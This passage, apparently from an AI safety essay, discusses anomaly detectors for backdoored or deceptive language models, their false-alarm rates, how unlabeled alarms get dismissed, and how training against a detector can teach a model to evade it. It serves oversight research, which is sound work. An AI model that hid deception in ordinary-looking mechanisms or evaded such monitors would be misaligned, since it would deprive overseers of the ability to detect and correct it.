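The SAE score has one practical advantage, which is that it identifies specific latents an investigator can examine. DeepMind's interpretability team still recommends SAEs for this kind of exploration.

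*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that checks a model's answer by making many small changes to the model's weights. It records how each change affects the model's performance on trusted examples and its confidence in the answer. Suppose an image model calls a picture an aeroplane. If it relied on ordinary features, changes that make it worse at recognising trusted aeroplanes should also make it less sure of this answer. If a hidden checkerboard pattern caused the answer, these two effects should be less closely related. The method avoids reading activations because attackers can craft inputs that produce normal-looking ones.

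This method scored at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including in models designed to keep their activations looking normal. It suits backdoors because they must leave the model's ordinary performance intact, and so tend to rely on weights that ordinary answers barely use. A model that deceives people with the same skills it uses for honest planning, like the AI in Soares's story, might not look unusual.

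Anomaly detectors rely on a set of trusted examples, which people can choose without naming the dangers to look for. But if a model is deceptive throughout those examples, the detector will learn to treat deception as normal.

### Acting on an alarm without a name

Suppose a company runs an anomaly detector on a million harmless transcripts and 100 in which the model is doing something dangerous. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts and catches 90 of the dangerous ones, it raises 10,090 alarms, none of which comes with an explanation. Only about one alarm in 112 is real. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 42 forty-hour weeks to review them all.

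A supervised probe for hacking with the same error rates would produce just as many false alarms, but a reviewer would know to look for hacking and could usually dismiss a transcript about cake recipes. When an alarm has no label, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the alarm was false or the transcript contains a danger they don't recognise. People would therefore be most likely to dismiss the alarms most relevant to non-human concepts.

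False alarms may also increase after deployment. A threshold that flags 1% of trusted examples can flag a much larger share of inputs when users bring new topics, languages or software, because these also differ from the trusted examples. Raising the threshold would leave fewer flags to review but would miss more real cases.

Even a well-founded alarm may not persuade decision-makers to withdraw a model or spend much more on safety. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to be enough, because people would want to see the model do something they recognise as seriously wrong. The post applies this even to a deception probe that activates suspiciously. An alarm is even harder to explain when nobody can name what it detected.

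This seems right for expensive decisions, but an overseer can respond to an unnamed alarm in cheaper ways:

- They can search for behaviour. An alarm shows where to look, and researchers can replay that moment with changes to the prompt, as Anthropic did with the model that called the real internet a simulation. If the model does something clearly harmful in a realistic variation, the behaviour becomes the evidence.
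- They can take precautions that are easy to reverse, such as pausing an agent, requiring approval for its next action or giving the task to a more trusted model. These precautions need no explanation, but applying them to 10,000 harmless transcripts would annoy a lot of users.
- They can group the alarms. Keenan and colleagues found early evidence that their method can separate different unusual mechanisms within one model. Reviewing a few examples from each group would take far less time than reading every transcript, and an NLA could suggest what the members of a group have in common.

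Redwood Research warns against searching too hard for bad behaviour, since enough effort might make any model look misaligned. Ten thousand alarms give investigators many places to search, so they would need to run the same search on transcripts that raised no alarm. If they found just as much bad behaviour there, the alarms would not be evidence of bad behaviour.

An alarm's record can also be a reason to trust it. If the same unnamed latent had been active before most confirmed cases of sabotage and almost never otherwise, an overseer could reasonably act on it without knowing what it represents. A company could commit to pausing a model when that latent becomes active, and the post lists such commitments among the possible uses of evidence from internals. But people can build this record only if they have recognised the earlier cases as sabotage.

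Developers might also use a detector to test which changes in training remove the problem, or train against the detector directly. The post considers this useful if the detector is robust enough. But training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. Evasion is hard to rule out when the detector's alarm has no label, because nobody knows what it means when the alarm stops.

The hardest case is an action whose harm people can't understand even after someone explains it. According to the post, methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue over an action in front of a human judge, should extend what people can understand, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, a perfectly accurate alarm could alert people that something was wrong, but they would have neither a description of the problem nor recognisable behaviour as evidence of it.
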